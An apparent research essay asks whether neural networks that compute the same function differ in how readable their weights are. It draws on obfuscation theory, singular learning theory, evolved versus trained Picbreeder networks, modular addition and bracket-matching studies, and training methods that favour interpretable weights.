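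Whichever picture is right, the hardness is a property of the function. It lowers p(f) for parities and pseudorandom functions, and puts all their encodings equally out of reach, including the readable ones. An obfuscated encoding of an easy function is a different case. Gradient descent quickly learns to output 0, for example, but no theorem about parity establishes which of the equivalent weight settings it will reach. An obfuscated encoding may contain pseudorandom parts that training could never learn as targets, but this does not rule the encoding out, because the data specify only the final output. A better reason to doubt that such parts would appear is that the loss for an easy function can reach its minimum without them, so no slope leads towards building them. This reason would no longer hold if something in the training rewarded concealment.

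## Do some implementations of a function occupy more of weight space than others?

Besides slopes, the size of a region in weight space can favour one weight setting over another. If chance partly determines where training ends, it will end in large regions more often than in small ones, and two implementations of the same function may lie in regions of very different size.

In the split p(θ) = p(f) · p(θ | f), simplicity bias concerns only p(f), the total probability of the fibre. A function can be probable because one of its implementations is very likely, or because it has a huge number of unlikely ones. The forum post *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* similarly argues that a function can be simple because a great many programs compute it, as well as because a short one does.

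Suppose p(f) is 0.1, and the fibre contains one tidy weight setting and 999 tangled ones. The tidy one could have a probability of 0.0001, the same as each of the others, or it could have nearly all of the 0.1. Simplicity bias is equally strong in both cases, so we couldn't tell them apart by measuring p(f) more precisely.

### Sampling from a fibre is a kind of obfuscation

If a procedure O takes a network, works out its function f, and samples weights exactly from p(θ | f), its output depends on the input network only through f. Two equivalent networks with the same architecture therefore give outputs with the same distribution. Like the obfuscator that returns the first equivalent circuit, O meets the security condition of indistinguishability obfuscation, even against analysts with unlimited time. This is an inference from the definitions, and it holds for any p(θ | f), flat or not.

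Cryptographers have used random equivalents in a similar way. *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (Canetti, Chamon and colleagues) proposes a standard under which an obfuscated circuit should look like the result of efficiently processing a random circuit with the same function. If the random circuit has the same length as the original, this standard is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation.

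The sampler fails the other condition, efficiency. Canetti and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample such circuits efficiently, or even how to check feasibly that a given circuit computes the identity. Both can be feasible for small networks. In the seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied, the most common function appears about once in 89 random draws, and checking all 128 possible inputs confirms each match. With 10,000 on/off inputs, checking every possible input is infeasible. An efficient sampler that worked for every network would be an efficient obfuscator secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and its existence would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. So if the hierarchy is infinite, no efficient training method can sample exactly from every fibre.

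The samples can still be readable, because the security condition protects only the choice of input network. For example, a network with one input, two hidden relu units, a relu output and no biases outputs 0 for every input in 3/8 of all draws, if each weight is independently as likely to be negative as positive. In two thirds of those cases, both outgoing weights are negative, so a reader can see at once that nothing pushes the output above zero. In the remaining third, one outgoing weight is positive, but the other unit responds to the same inputs and its negative contribution outweighs the positive one. Sampling from this fibre is perfectly secure, and every sample is easy to read.

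When there is more room to implement a function, a typical implementation may be harder to read. Canetti and colleagues study reversible circuits, in which each gate may flip one bit depending on two others. Their intuition is that a random equivalent circuit much longer than the original hides essentially everything about the original's shorter segments from any feasible analysis. They stress that even if the formal assumption behind their construction is false, it may be impossible to refute efficiently. Neural networks also tend to have far more weights than a simple function needs, but nobody has shown that the intuition carries over to them.

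### From volume to the local learning coefficient

When weights are real numbers, any single setting has probability zero, so it makes more sense to compare regions. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, does this for Bayesian learning. The posterior probability density of each setting is proportional to its prior density times e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them.

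Within a region, settings whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The region's probability is therefore roughly e^(−nL), with L now the minimum loss, times the volume of the settings within 1/n of that minimum. The volume within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Setting ε = 1/n gives

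probability ∝ e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

The free energy is minus the logarithm of this, up to a constant:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

A region with lower free energy is more probable, so among equally accurate regions the posterior favours those with lower λ.

Suppose a change of size u in one weight raises the loss by u². The loss stays within ε as long as |u| is below √ε, so that weight adds 1/2 to λ. If the loss rises only by u⁴, the weight adds 1/4, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. Weights can also compensate for each other, as in the loss (u + v)², which *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives as an example. Its low-loss settings form a strip whose area shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is 1/2 although there are two weights.

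Now take two regions with equal loss, one with λ = 10 and one with λ = 12, and let n = 1,000,000. The logarithm of the odds is

(12 − 10) · ln 1,000,000 ≈ 27.6

so the region with λ = 10 is about 10^12 times as probable, other terms being equal. Accuracy can still outweigh this. The region with λ = 12 would come out ahead if its loss were lower by more than about 0.000028 per example.

The "other terms" include constant factors in the volume, which λ does not measure. For example, λ is the same for relu(x) and relu(4x)/4, because rescaling the weights is a smooth, reversible change, and such changes leave λ unchanged (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). Yet the band of settings in which the two weights multiply to nearly 1 is about 2.8 times as wide around relu(x) as around relu(4x)/4. That ratio stays the same as the amount of training data grows,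 whereas a difference in λ matters more.

### One function with two values of λ

Equivalent weight settings can differ in λ even in a very small model. Take a linear unit that reads 50 independently varying inputs, and suppose that its contribution to the output should be zero:

a · (w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀) = 0

Setting the output weight a to 0 switches the unit off, whatever its incoming weights are. Only a then has to stay near zero, so λ is 1/2. Setting all 50 incoming weights to zero also switches the unit off, whatever the nonzero value of a, but then 50 numbers have to stay near zero, so λ is 25. With a million examples and other terms equal, the posterior odds are about 10^147 to 1 in favour of switching the unit off at its output.

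The favoured version is the harder one to interpret. Its hidden unit still responds to the inputs, although nothing downstream uses the response, whereas the other version's unit is silent. (Weight decay would eventually shrink the idle weights in both.)

### Turing machines that misread their own programs

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) applied the same theory to ordinary programs. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) develops it into an account of how a program's internal structure affects the volume around it.

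A Turing machine follows a table that specifies, for each combination of tape symbol and internal state, which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move. This table is the machine's program, and a universal machine can run any program by reading its table. Murfet and Troiani replace each instruction in the table with a probability distribution, so the universal machine may get a wrong value each time it looks one up. In the space of these noisy programs, an ordinary program is a point where every instruction is certain, and slightly noisy versions of it surround that point. An error syndrome is a record of which look-ups went wrong in a run.

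The theory can then use a loss that squares the probability of a wrong answer and averages it over the inputs. Let g_i(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of kind i spoils the answer to input x. Murfet and Troiani show that, at a correct program,

½ · ∂²(loss)/∂w_i∂w_j = the average of g_i(x) · g_j(x) over the inputs

If a kind of misreading never spoils an answer on its own, the loss is flat in that direction to second order.

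Murfet and Troiani's main worked example is detectA, a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It moves right past each B and switches to its accepting state when it reads an A. Its table allows 30 kinds of misreading, and they work out the effect of each when the machine runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Twenty-four kinds never make the answer wrong on their own, for instance because they change a symbol that the machine will not look at again. Three of the other six affect only the answer for the string BA, so together they produce one independent constraint. That leaves four curved directions out of 30. One of these comes from the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state after it has read an A, where an error could obviously change the answer.

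Murfet and Troiani conclude that two algorithms computing the same function can have different geometries, and that the posterior can therefore give one more probability than the other. This conclusion rests on the general theory, and their calculations for detectA don't demonstrate it. The calculations compare the detectA machine with a second machine for the same task, which Clift and colleagues had found by sampling, but only in one direction, where the two have the same curvature.

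The geometry also depends on how the universal machine executes programs. If it recognises part of a program and looks up the answer in a built-in table, the structure of that part does not affect the loss. Murfet and Troiani accept that an algorithm has no geometry of its own. The volume around an implementation therefore depends on the system that runs it, which for a neural network includes the architecture.

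### Why a longer program can have more volume

The forum post *Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) explains that λ depends on whether a program can recover from misreading its instructions, not just on how many it uses. Let w be the probability of misreading an instruction. If one misreading spoils the answer, the probability of a wrong answer grows like w, the loss grows like w², and the instruction adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from one misreading, a wrong answer requires two, the loss grows like w⁴ or more slowly, and the instruction adds at most 1/4. If it can recover from k misreadings, the instruction adds at most 1/(2(k + 1)).

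For example, a program with 100 instructions has a λ of 50 if each instruction has one possible wrong value and affects the answers independently of the others. Suppose the program instead runs its calculation three times and takes a majority vote, and that this requires 20 extra instructions with no protection against errors. The original 100 then contribute at most 25 to λ and the extra 20 at most 10, so λ falls to 35 or less. With a million examples, the posterior favours the longer program by at least 10^90 to 1, other terms being equal.

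It is unclear how far error correction can lower λ in real programs. Murfet and Troiani note that no later step can repair an error in the last state a machine writes, and that the correction mechanism can itself suffer errors. They prove an upper limit on λ only for the case where errors are confined to a chosen set of instructions and the program recovers from any small number of those errors. For the 24 harmless directions of detectA, the limit is 6, compared with 12 without error correction.

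It is not known whether neural network training favours error correction. *Simple versus Short* suggests looking at "backup heads", parts of a transformer's attention layers that can take over when another part fails. Ji and colleagues found redundancy in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Disabling all eight attention heads in its first layer together harmed its bracket matching far more than the summed effects of disabling each head alone. This fits the prediction, but redundancy could have other causes, such as the duplicates that gradient descent produces when the starting weights are small.

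### Does training follow the volume?

All these odds describe the Bayesian posterior, and SGD does not in general sample from it. Mingard and colleagues compared which functions SGD and Bayesian sampling find, so their results don't directly support applying the odds to SGD within a fibre.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior. They find it more reasonable to make the weaker claim that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the neighbourhood that contains it, even if the distribution inside that neighbourhood is not Bayesian. The weaker claim might apply to a choice between two distant implementations of a function, but not to a choice between neighbouring ones such as relu(x) and relu(4x)/4.

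The Bayesian account requires noise in training. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance of each relu unit, so it cannot drift to a part of the fibre with more volume. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the general point that running noiseless training forever need not give the same result as running noisy training forever and then reducing the noise to zero, because the noiseless version can stay trapped in one part of weight space. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a modified posterior that accounts for which places it can reach. A large region then has little advantage if the routes to it are narrow.

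There is some evidence that λ influences ordinary training. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested parentheses, using data that also fit a cruder rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. They looked for training examples that both rules label identically but that would change λ more for one rule than for the other. Adding one set of these examples raised λ for the nesting rule and barely changed it for the cruder one. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned the cruder rule, and average accuracy on strings where the rules disagree fell from 0.310 to 0.004. Another set was meant to raise λ for the cruder rule, but it lowered λ for both rules, much more for the nesting rule, and accuracy rose to 0.497.

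Changing the data also changes the slopes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of volume. The two rules are different functions that agree only on the training data, so the result is evidence about p(f). A test of p(θ | f) would need two implementations that agree on every input.

### Measuring λ in large models

Calculating λ exactly is hard even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds on λ at singular points, where the set of solutions is not smooth, and notes that an earlier formula can give results far from the known values.

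For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They run noisy gradient descent from the trained weights, add a force that pulls it back toward them, and measure how much the average loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does this for transformers with adaptive step sizes. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests such samplers on cases where the correct scaling is known and finds that they recover real information about local volume, although no theory guarantees that they explore the whole posterior properly.

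Keeping an estimate of λ local is hard in a model with a billion weights. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. A pull toward the original weights strong enough to prevent this produces an estimate that reflects only the prior. They therefore restricted the samples to weight settings that preserve the predictions and examined the curvature there. The curvatures range from steep to nearly flat without a gap, so the number of constrained directions keeps rising as the measurement becomes more sensitive, and no single value of λ stands out.

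Estimates of λ may still be useful for comparing components. For bracket matching, the ranking of the model's 144 components by estimated λ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by how much removing each one changed the predictions. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume directly instead of using the exponent. They estimate that random initial weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost the same as the trained Pythia 31M, a much smaller model. They also found that networks that overfit occupy smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalise well. Neither result compares different implementations of the same function.

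### Does more volume mean more readable weights?

Even if training followed volume perfectly, the resulting weights would not necessarily be more readable. A low λ means that many small changes to the weights do little harm. Irrelevant activity can create this tolerance, as in the unit switched off at its output, and so can redundant calculations, as in the program with a majority vote.

The constant function 0 is a harder test, because its fibre contains both the all-zero network and the network that checks 60,000 random requirements. Almost certainly, each of the 2^10,000 possible inputs fails more than 200 of the requirements. The signal into the checking network's output unit is then always at least 200 below the threshold, so every sufficiently small change to that network's weights leaves the output at 0. Only about half of the small changes to the all-zero network leave its output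 at 0, because raising the output unit's bias makes the output positive.

In both cases, the volume of perfectly accurate settings stays constant as ε shrinks, so λ is 0 and extra data cannot favour the readable network. The region immediately around it contains about half as much usable volume. Weight decay or a prior that favours small weights does give the all-zero network an advantage, but because of its norm.

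## How different are the insides of networks that compute the same function?

To find out whether training produces tangled weights in practice, researchers have to compare the mechanisms of two networks that compute the same function. Few experiments do this. The comparison is most useful when one of the networks is known to be orderly. A website for breeding pictures happened to supply such networks.

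### A picture that shows the whole function

Visitors to Picbreeder bred images by picking one or more parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated the small neural networks that generated the chosen images to produce the next 15. Visitors could publish their images, and others could continue breeding from them. Nobody set a target, but over many rounds people turned abstract blobs into butterflies, apples and a skull.

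Each network draws its image one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's coordinates x and y, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns three numbers that set the hue, saturation and brightness. The image is therefore a table of the network's outputs for every point on the grid, much like the 128-row tables in the Boolean experiments. A hidden unit's activity at every pixel can also be drawn as an image, which lets a reader see all of the unit's behaviour at once.

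In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used this to compare the evolved network that draws a skull with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same image.

### Retraining the skull

NEAT adds units and connections one at a time, so the evolved skull network is an irregular graph in which some connections skip far ahead. Kumar and colleagues tried to train this graph from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck on poor images. They then converted it into an ordinary layered network. They sorted the units so that each came after the units it depended on, and put units that could run in parallel into the same layer. Where a connection skipped layers, they added units that copied the value forward. The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the original.

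Next they gave the layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, using all the pixels of a 256-by-256 image. The two skulls look the same.

The evolved weights are one possible weight setting of the architecture that gradient descent trained. They are a known orderly implementation of the skull, so premise 2 holds in this case. The experiment tests premise 3, that training reaches such implementations.

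The functions match closely but not exactly. Kumar and colleagues call the images identical, but training only reduced the squared error to a small value. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the butterfly in *Are UFOs Real?* and describe the outputs as "nearly identical". The two papers share two authors, so this isn't an independent replication. Different outputs can also produce the same image, because changing the sign of the brightness output or adding a whole number to the hue has no effect on it. The two skull networks therefore agree only approximately on the training inputs and may not belong to the same fibre. Still, errors too small to see in the image hardly explain the differences inside the networks.

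### Inside the two skulls

The evolved network contains only 24 distinct patterns of activity, and its other units repeat them. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Such a network can easily produce symmetry because some of its units apply a bell-shaped function, 2e^(−x²) − 1. This function has the same value at x and −x, so anything computed from that value alone is also symmetric.

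The trained network has far more distinct patterns. Many are patchworks of fine detail that look little like a skull. The left and right halves do not match in any of the 12 layers before the output.

Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, through several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. The evolved skull approaches the opposite, a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that training a network towards one fixed objective tends to produce both fracture and entanglement, whether by gradient descent or another method. In the terms used here, the trained skull is tangled but not obfuscated in any interesting sense, since anyone can see its whole function by running it on every pixel.

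Kumar and colleagues also swept single weights, varying one while holding the others fixed, to see how the image changed. In the evolved skull, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained skull, the sweeps produce meaningless distortions that almost always break the symmetry. One weight in the evolved apple swings the stem from side to side, whereas in the trained apple a weight that changes the apple's size also alters its stem. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but the full set of sweeps is public.

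A sweep changes the function, so it shows which other functions lie nearby in weight space. Weight settings that compute the same function can have quite different neighbours. In the two-unit version of |x|, changing an output weight tilts one arm of the V. In the six-unit version, changing one member of the cancelling pair adds a kink at x = 0.4. These differences matter a lot for editing a network or training it further, but the pictures of the units are more direct evidence of how readable it is.

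### Could the trained skull be tidier than it looks?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has order along combinations of units, which the unit-by-unit pictures would miss. They first redrew each layer using its principal components, the combinations of units that account for most of the variation in activity. The trained network looked slightly more orderly, but still far less so than the evolved skull. They also replaced the single-weight sweeps with sweeps along random directions, which do not depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its structure.

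The second check also tests whether the trained network is just the evolved one seen from a rotated set of axes. If it were, its random sweeps should look about as orderly as the evolved network's, because a random direction is still random after a rotation. They look less orderly. Neither check rules out a different kind of order, such as one that appears only after a nonlinear change of coordinates.

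These networks are also unusual in mixing bell curves, sine waves and other functions, so Kumar and colleagues trained standard ReLU networks on the same three images. The hidden units now showed recognisable skull shapes, overlaid with erratic fine detail that cancelled out by the output.

That detail resembles the cancelling pair in the |x| network, on a larger scale, and it suggests a limit on the whole experiment. Cancelling signals increase the weight norm, so weight decay pushes against them, but the paper's account of training mentions no weight decay. Every step also used all the pixels, which removes the batch noise that makes SGD drift along lines of settings that compute the same function. Two of the main pressures on p(θ | f) were therefore missing. The trained skull is good evidence about plain gradient descent from ordinary random weights, but it is an open question how much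 of the mess would remain after a more typical training run.

Each network here draws only one picture, so the findings may not apply to larger models. Kumar and colleagues respond with examples from language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to draw an ape's hand with one.

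These failures suggest fracture, but they occur in the outputs. A model that can add pencils but not poultry computes a different function from one that can add both, so the examples are weak evidence about weight settings that compute the same function. Studies of networks' internal mechanisms are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer that learned the board game Othello and tracked the board with many narrow rules, often specific to particular squares. They also cite an analysis of a Claude model that added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule for numbers of roughly that size.

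They accept that more data might unify such pieces. But it might only cover more cases while leaving them fractured, and we cannot tell which has happened from correct answers alone. Sheppard and colleagues find the evidence from large models mixed. They point to orderly geometric structures that language models use for counting, days of the week and colours, but also to a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that topics with plenty of training data may be better organised than sparse ones. They also cite Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) as suggesting that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

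### Where does the evolved order come from?

The evolved skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of its ancestry, long before they looked like a skull. Something like a face with eyes and a mouth appeared in between. Each new feature built on units that were already symmetric. Gradient descent was trained on the finished image from the start, so nothing favored learning the symmetry first.

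NEAT may have helped, because it starts with tiny networks and adds parts gradually. But in 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that evolution isn't the whole explanation and that the lack of a target mattered more.

The visitors' choices could also have favoured orderly weights directly. They picked among mutated networks, and a mutation often changes a few weights. If most mutations of a network ruin its picture, the next screen shows mostly ruined pictures and the lineage probably ends there. Over many generations, this selects for networks in which small changes to the weights have sensible effects, which is close to what the sweeps measure. Kumar and colleagues make a related point about "evolvability". So the evolved skull proves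 that an orderly implementation exists, but it isn't a fair sample of how networks usually implement simple functions.

Rerunning Picbreeder would help separate these causes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes such a rerun, with AI models in place of the human visitors, but the rerun is meant to recreate the conditions of the original, not necessarily the quality of its representations.

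Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested another explanation for the order, the evolved network's sparse wiring. They kept the wiring, drew new random values for the remaining weights and trained with the optimiser Adam. With the right training settings, the network became partly orderly, with strikingly many symmetric units, so some of the skull's order comes from its architecture. They also tested the effect of depth by adding or removing up to three layers, pruning each network in the same way, and scoring it by how many of its weights they could disturb while an AI judge still recognised the object. For each image, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped quickly on either side.

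A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to holding the function fixed. The input is three on/off switches, each of which adds a striped pattern to the output. The training data include all eight possible inputs, so networks that fit the data well compute nearly the same function. Do and colleagues called a network orderly if its first-layer units tended to respond to one switch each. They trained ten networks at each combination of width and depth. Orderly solutions were most common at a width of six units and became rarer in wider networks.

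Their explanation is that wider networks have so many disorderly solutions that the orderly ones take up a vanishing share of weight space. The experiment is more convincing than the theory. Their proof counts a network as orderly only if each unit has a small, fixed number of nonzero incoming weights. In a wider network, some weights must then be exactly zero, and such settings have no volume. They also claim that the orderly share approaches 1 at the best width and depth, but their figures for that point fall from about 0.05 for two patterns to 5 × 10^(−19) for ten.

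The rest of the follow-up work adds little direct evidence. Sheppard and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Xu that applies measures from image analysis, such as total variation, to the activity in these picture-drawing networks. Sheppard and colleagues also introduce a regulariser that makes the trained butterfly network's units more orderly. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that minimising average error systematically produces fractured representations, because an encoding and the mechanism that reads it can change together without affecting the fit. The paper reports no experiments.

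### Handcrafted and trained classifiers

Researchers can also build the orderly network by hand instead of evolving it. Bleher (2026) did this in *The Tangled Web They Weave* for the task of deciding which quadrant a point (x, y) lies in. In one handcrafted network, four first-layer units detect x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0, and four second-layer units combine these into quadrants. In a narrower handcrafted network, three first-layer units each mix both coordinates. Bleher then trained networks with the same two architectures and also tested some with random, untrained weights.

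To compare them, Bleher counted directed simplices. A directed simplex is an ordered list of units in which suppressing all the units before the last at once noticeably changes the last one's activity. Every shorter list taken from it in the same order must also qualify, and single units count as simplices. The test suppresses units by changing the network's input, so the hidden activity is always something the network could produce. A high count means that many groups of units depend on each other. The table gives counts for points that the network clearly assigns to one quadrant, and the range covers all four quadrants. For untrained weights, the points are those that the trained counterpart clearly assigns to one quadrant.

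| First-layer units | Weights | Accuracy | Directed simplices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Handcrafted | 100% | 22 |
| 4 | Trained | 99.7% | 24–220 |
| 4 | Random | about 25% | 8–419 |
| 3 | Handcrafted | 86.6% | 13–23 |
| 3 | Trained | 99.9% | 32–365 |
| 3 | Random | about 25% | 7–327 |

The contrast is larger in the narrower architecture, where the handcrafted network has 13 to 23 simplices and the trained one has 32 to 365. But these two networks do not compute the same function. The handcrafted one gets more than an eighth of the points wrong. In the bottom-right quadrant, it recognises only a strip near the diagonal, where |x + y| < 1. The trained network's extra simplices might therefore help it do the task better.

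The wider architecture gives a fairer comparison, because its handcrafted and trained versions can disagree on at most about three points in a thousand. Its trained versions also have higher counts, 24 to 220, compared with 22 for the handcrafted one. But the random networks, which can't do the task, have counts just as high. As Bleher concludes, the size of these structures doesn't show that the network learned them. Any weights not arranged by hand might produce these higher counts.

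The weights are more informative here. In the wider trained network, two first-layer units depend mainly on one coordinate and two mix both, so training produced a network between tidy and mixed. Whether a unit counts as mixed depends on which features the reader has in mind. If the natural features were the diagonals x + y and x − y, the narrower handcrafted network would have the pure units and the wider one the mixed units.

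### Two ways to add on a clock

Training sometimes produces a mechanism that people can read. Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer trained with weight decay performs this addition. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same position as 60°, where 2 is.

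Later that year, Zhong and colleagues reported a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the first method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. The method is weak for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no angle.

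The formulas make the difference exact. Let k be a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The score that each method gives to a possible answer c is, up to scale,

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Both are highest when c is the right answer. In the pizza algorithm, the extra factor shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. With p = 59, k = 1 and a and b 29 apart, it is 0.027. A second circle with k = 20 compensates, because its factor for the same pair is 0.86.

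If both networks are perfectly accurate, they give the same answer for all 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. They therefore compute the same function if we count only the answers as the output, but not if we count the scores, because the pizza network's scores also depend on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the initial weights could switch training from one method to the other, and that some networks ran several methods in parallel. Later work disputes that the methods are really different. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied all units with the same value of k as one group, and found that the supposed clock and pizza architectures learn equivalent representations. A companion paper by McCracken and colleagues, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*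 (2025), describes a single scheme that covers both, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem in which each circle narrows down the answer and several circles together single it out.

Using several circles widens the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. With p = 59 and only k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, a margin of about 0.006. Adding the scores from k = 20 raises the right answer to 2 and the best wrong answer, which is off by three, to 1.944, so the margin is about ten times larger.

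How different two mechanisms are depends on the level of description. Two networks can use the same scheme with different individual units, and a reader who knows the scheme has a head start on understanding a new network. Modular addition is also a counterexample to any claim that gradient descent always produces tangled mechanisms for simple functions, but a mild one, because researchers needed considerable work to find the mechanism even though they chose a task with a known mathematical structure.

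### Brackets without a visible stack

Matching brackets is another simple task. After "( [ ]", a network should predict that the next closing bracket, if there is one, is ")". The obvious method, which a programmer would use, is to keep a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the latest on top. One might expect a transformer to do the same by focusing its attention on the latest bracket still open.

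Wen and colleagues tested this expectation in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), for strings with a limited depth of nesting. They proved that two-layer transformers can solve the task with a very wide range of attention patterns, including nearly random ones. The main condition is roughly that a completed pair of brackets has no effect on later predictions. Almost any attention pattern can meet this condition if the brackets' signals compensate for it. For example, if the second layer gives an opening bracket three times as much attention as its partner, the pair still cancels when the closing bracket's signal is three times as strong and has the opposite sign.

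In their experiments, standard training also produced very different attention patterns, including some that looked nothing like a stack, even when they heavily restricted the architecture. Networks with high accuracy do not necessarily compute the same function, but the theorem also covers exact solutions. The cancellation rule describes the mechanism in one sentence. However, it concerns how attention and signals combine, so a reader who inspects only the attention patterns will not find it.

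## Can a readable version be trained for, or recovered afterwards?

Ordinary training produces tidy mechanisms on some tasks and scattered ones on others. Researchers can add something to training that favours readable weights, which acts directly on p(θ | f). Or they can leave training alone and look afterwards for a more readable weight setting that computes the same function, or at least for a good description of the weights that training reached.

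### Rewarding regular activity

In the evolved butterfly network, each hidden unit draws a regular picture, and regular pictures compress well. Sheppard and colleagues turned this into a training signal. Alongside the network that draws the butterfly they train a second one, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO). It is an autoencoder: it squeezes a unit's activity over all the pixels into two numbers, then rebuilds the whole pattern from them as well as it can. The first network minimises

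task loss + λ · (the autoencoder's reconstruction error)

Sheppard and colleagues rescale each unit's activity to a fixed spread so that the network can't lower the second term just by shrinking its activity. They also update the autoencoder only on the activity it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all the activity, it would adapt to the messiest units and stop penalising them. A second version compresses the activity of a whole layer on one input, rather than that of one unit on all inputs.

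The butterfly's hidden units became visibly more symmetric. In the first version, many repeat the same regular pattern, and in the second, many show the butterfly's main outline. This order slightly reduced accuracy, since both networks draw the butterfly's small body a little worse than the unregularised network does. The outcome depends on the random initial weights, and the published pictures show successful runs.

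To get a measurable effect, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where 1/2 = 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The training set was half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such a network gets its training problems right within 1,000 steps but fails nearly all the others until much later, when its accuracy on them suddenly rises. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The table gives the median number of steps to 99% accuracy on the unseen half, over eight runs.

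| What the autoencoder compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no UFO) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One hidden unit at a time | 48,000 | one run of eight succeeded |
| A layer's hidden units together | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| One attention weight at a time | 8,000 | 11,000 (six runs of eight succeeded) |
| A layer's attention weights together | 13,000 | 16,000 |

Measured in steps, the best result is about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it, but each step takes more computation because the autoencoder also has to run and learn. In the version that compresses a layer's attention weights together, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also brought the median down to 33,000, so any pressure towards fewer dimensions produces part of the gain.

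The butterfly is better evidence on readability than the grokking speed-ups. Its function stays nearly the same while the hidden activity changes, which is the effect a pressure on p(θ | f) should have. A transformer's answers before and after grokking agree only on the training problems, so the speed-ups mainly concern which function training finds, and how soon. They don't measure whether a person could follow the resulting mechanism, since a pattern that two numbers can encode may still mean nothing to a reader.

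### Transformers with almost no connections

A blunter way to get readable weights is to force most of them to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer entries as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

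They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in dense models with the same overall loss. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

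The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (units and channels) and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the string has to close.

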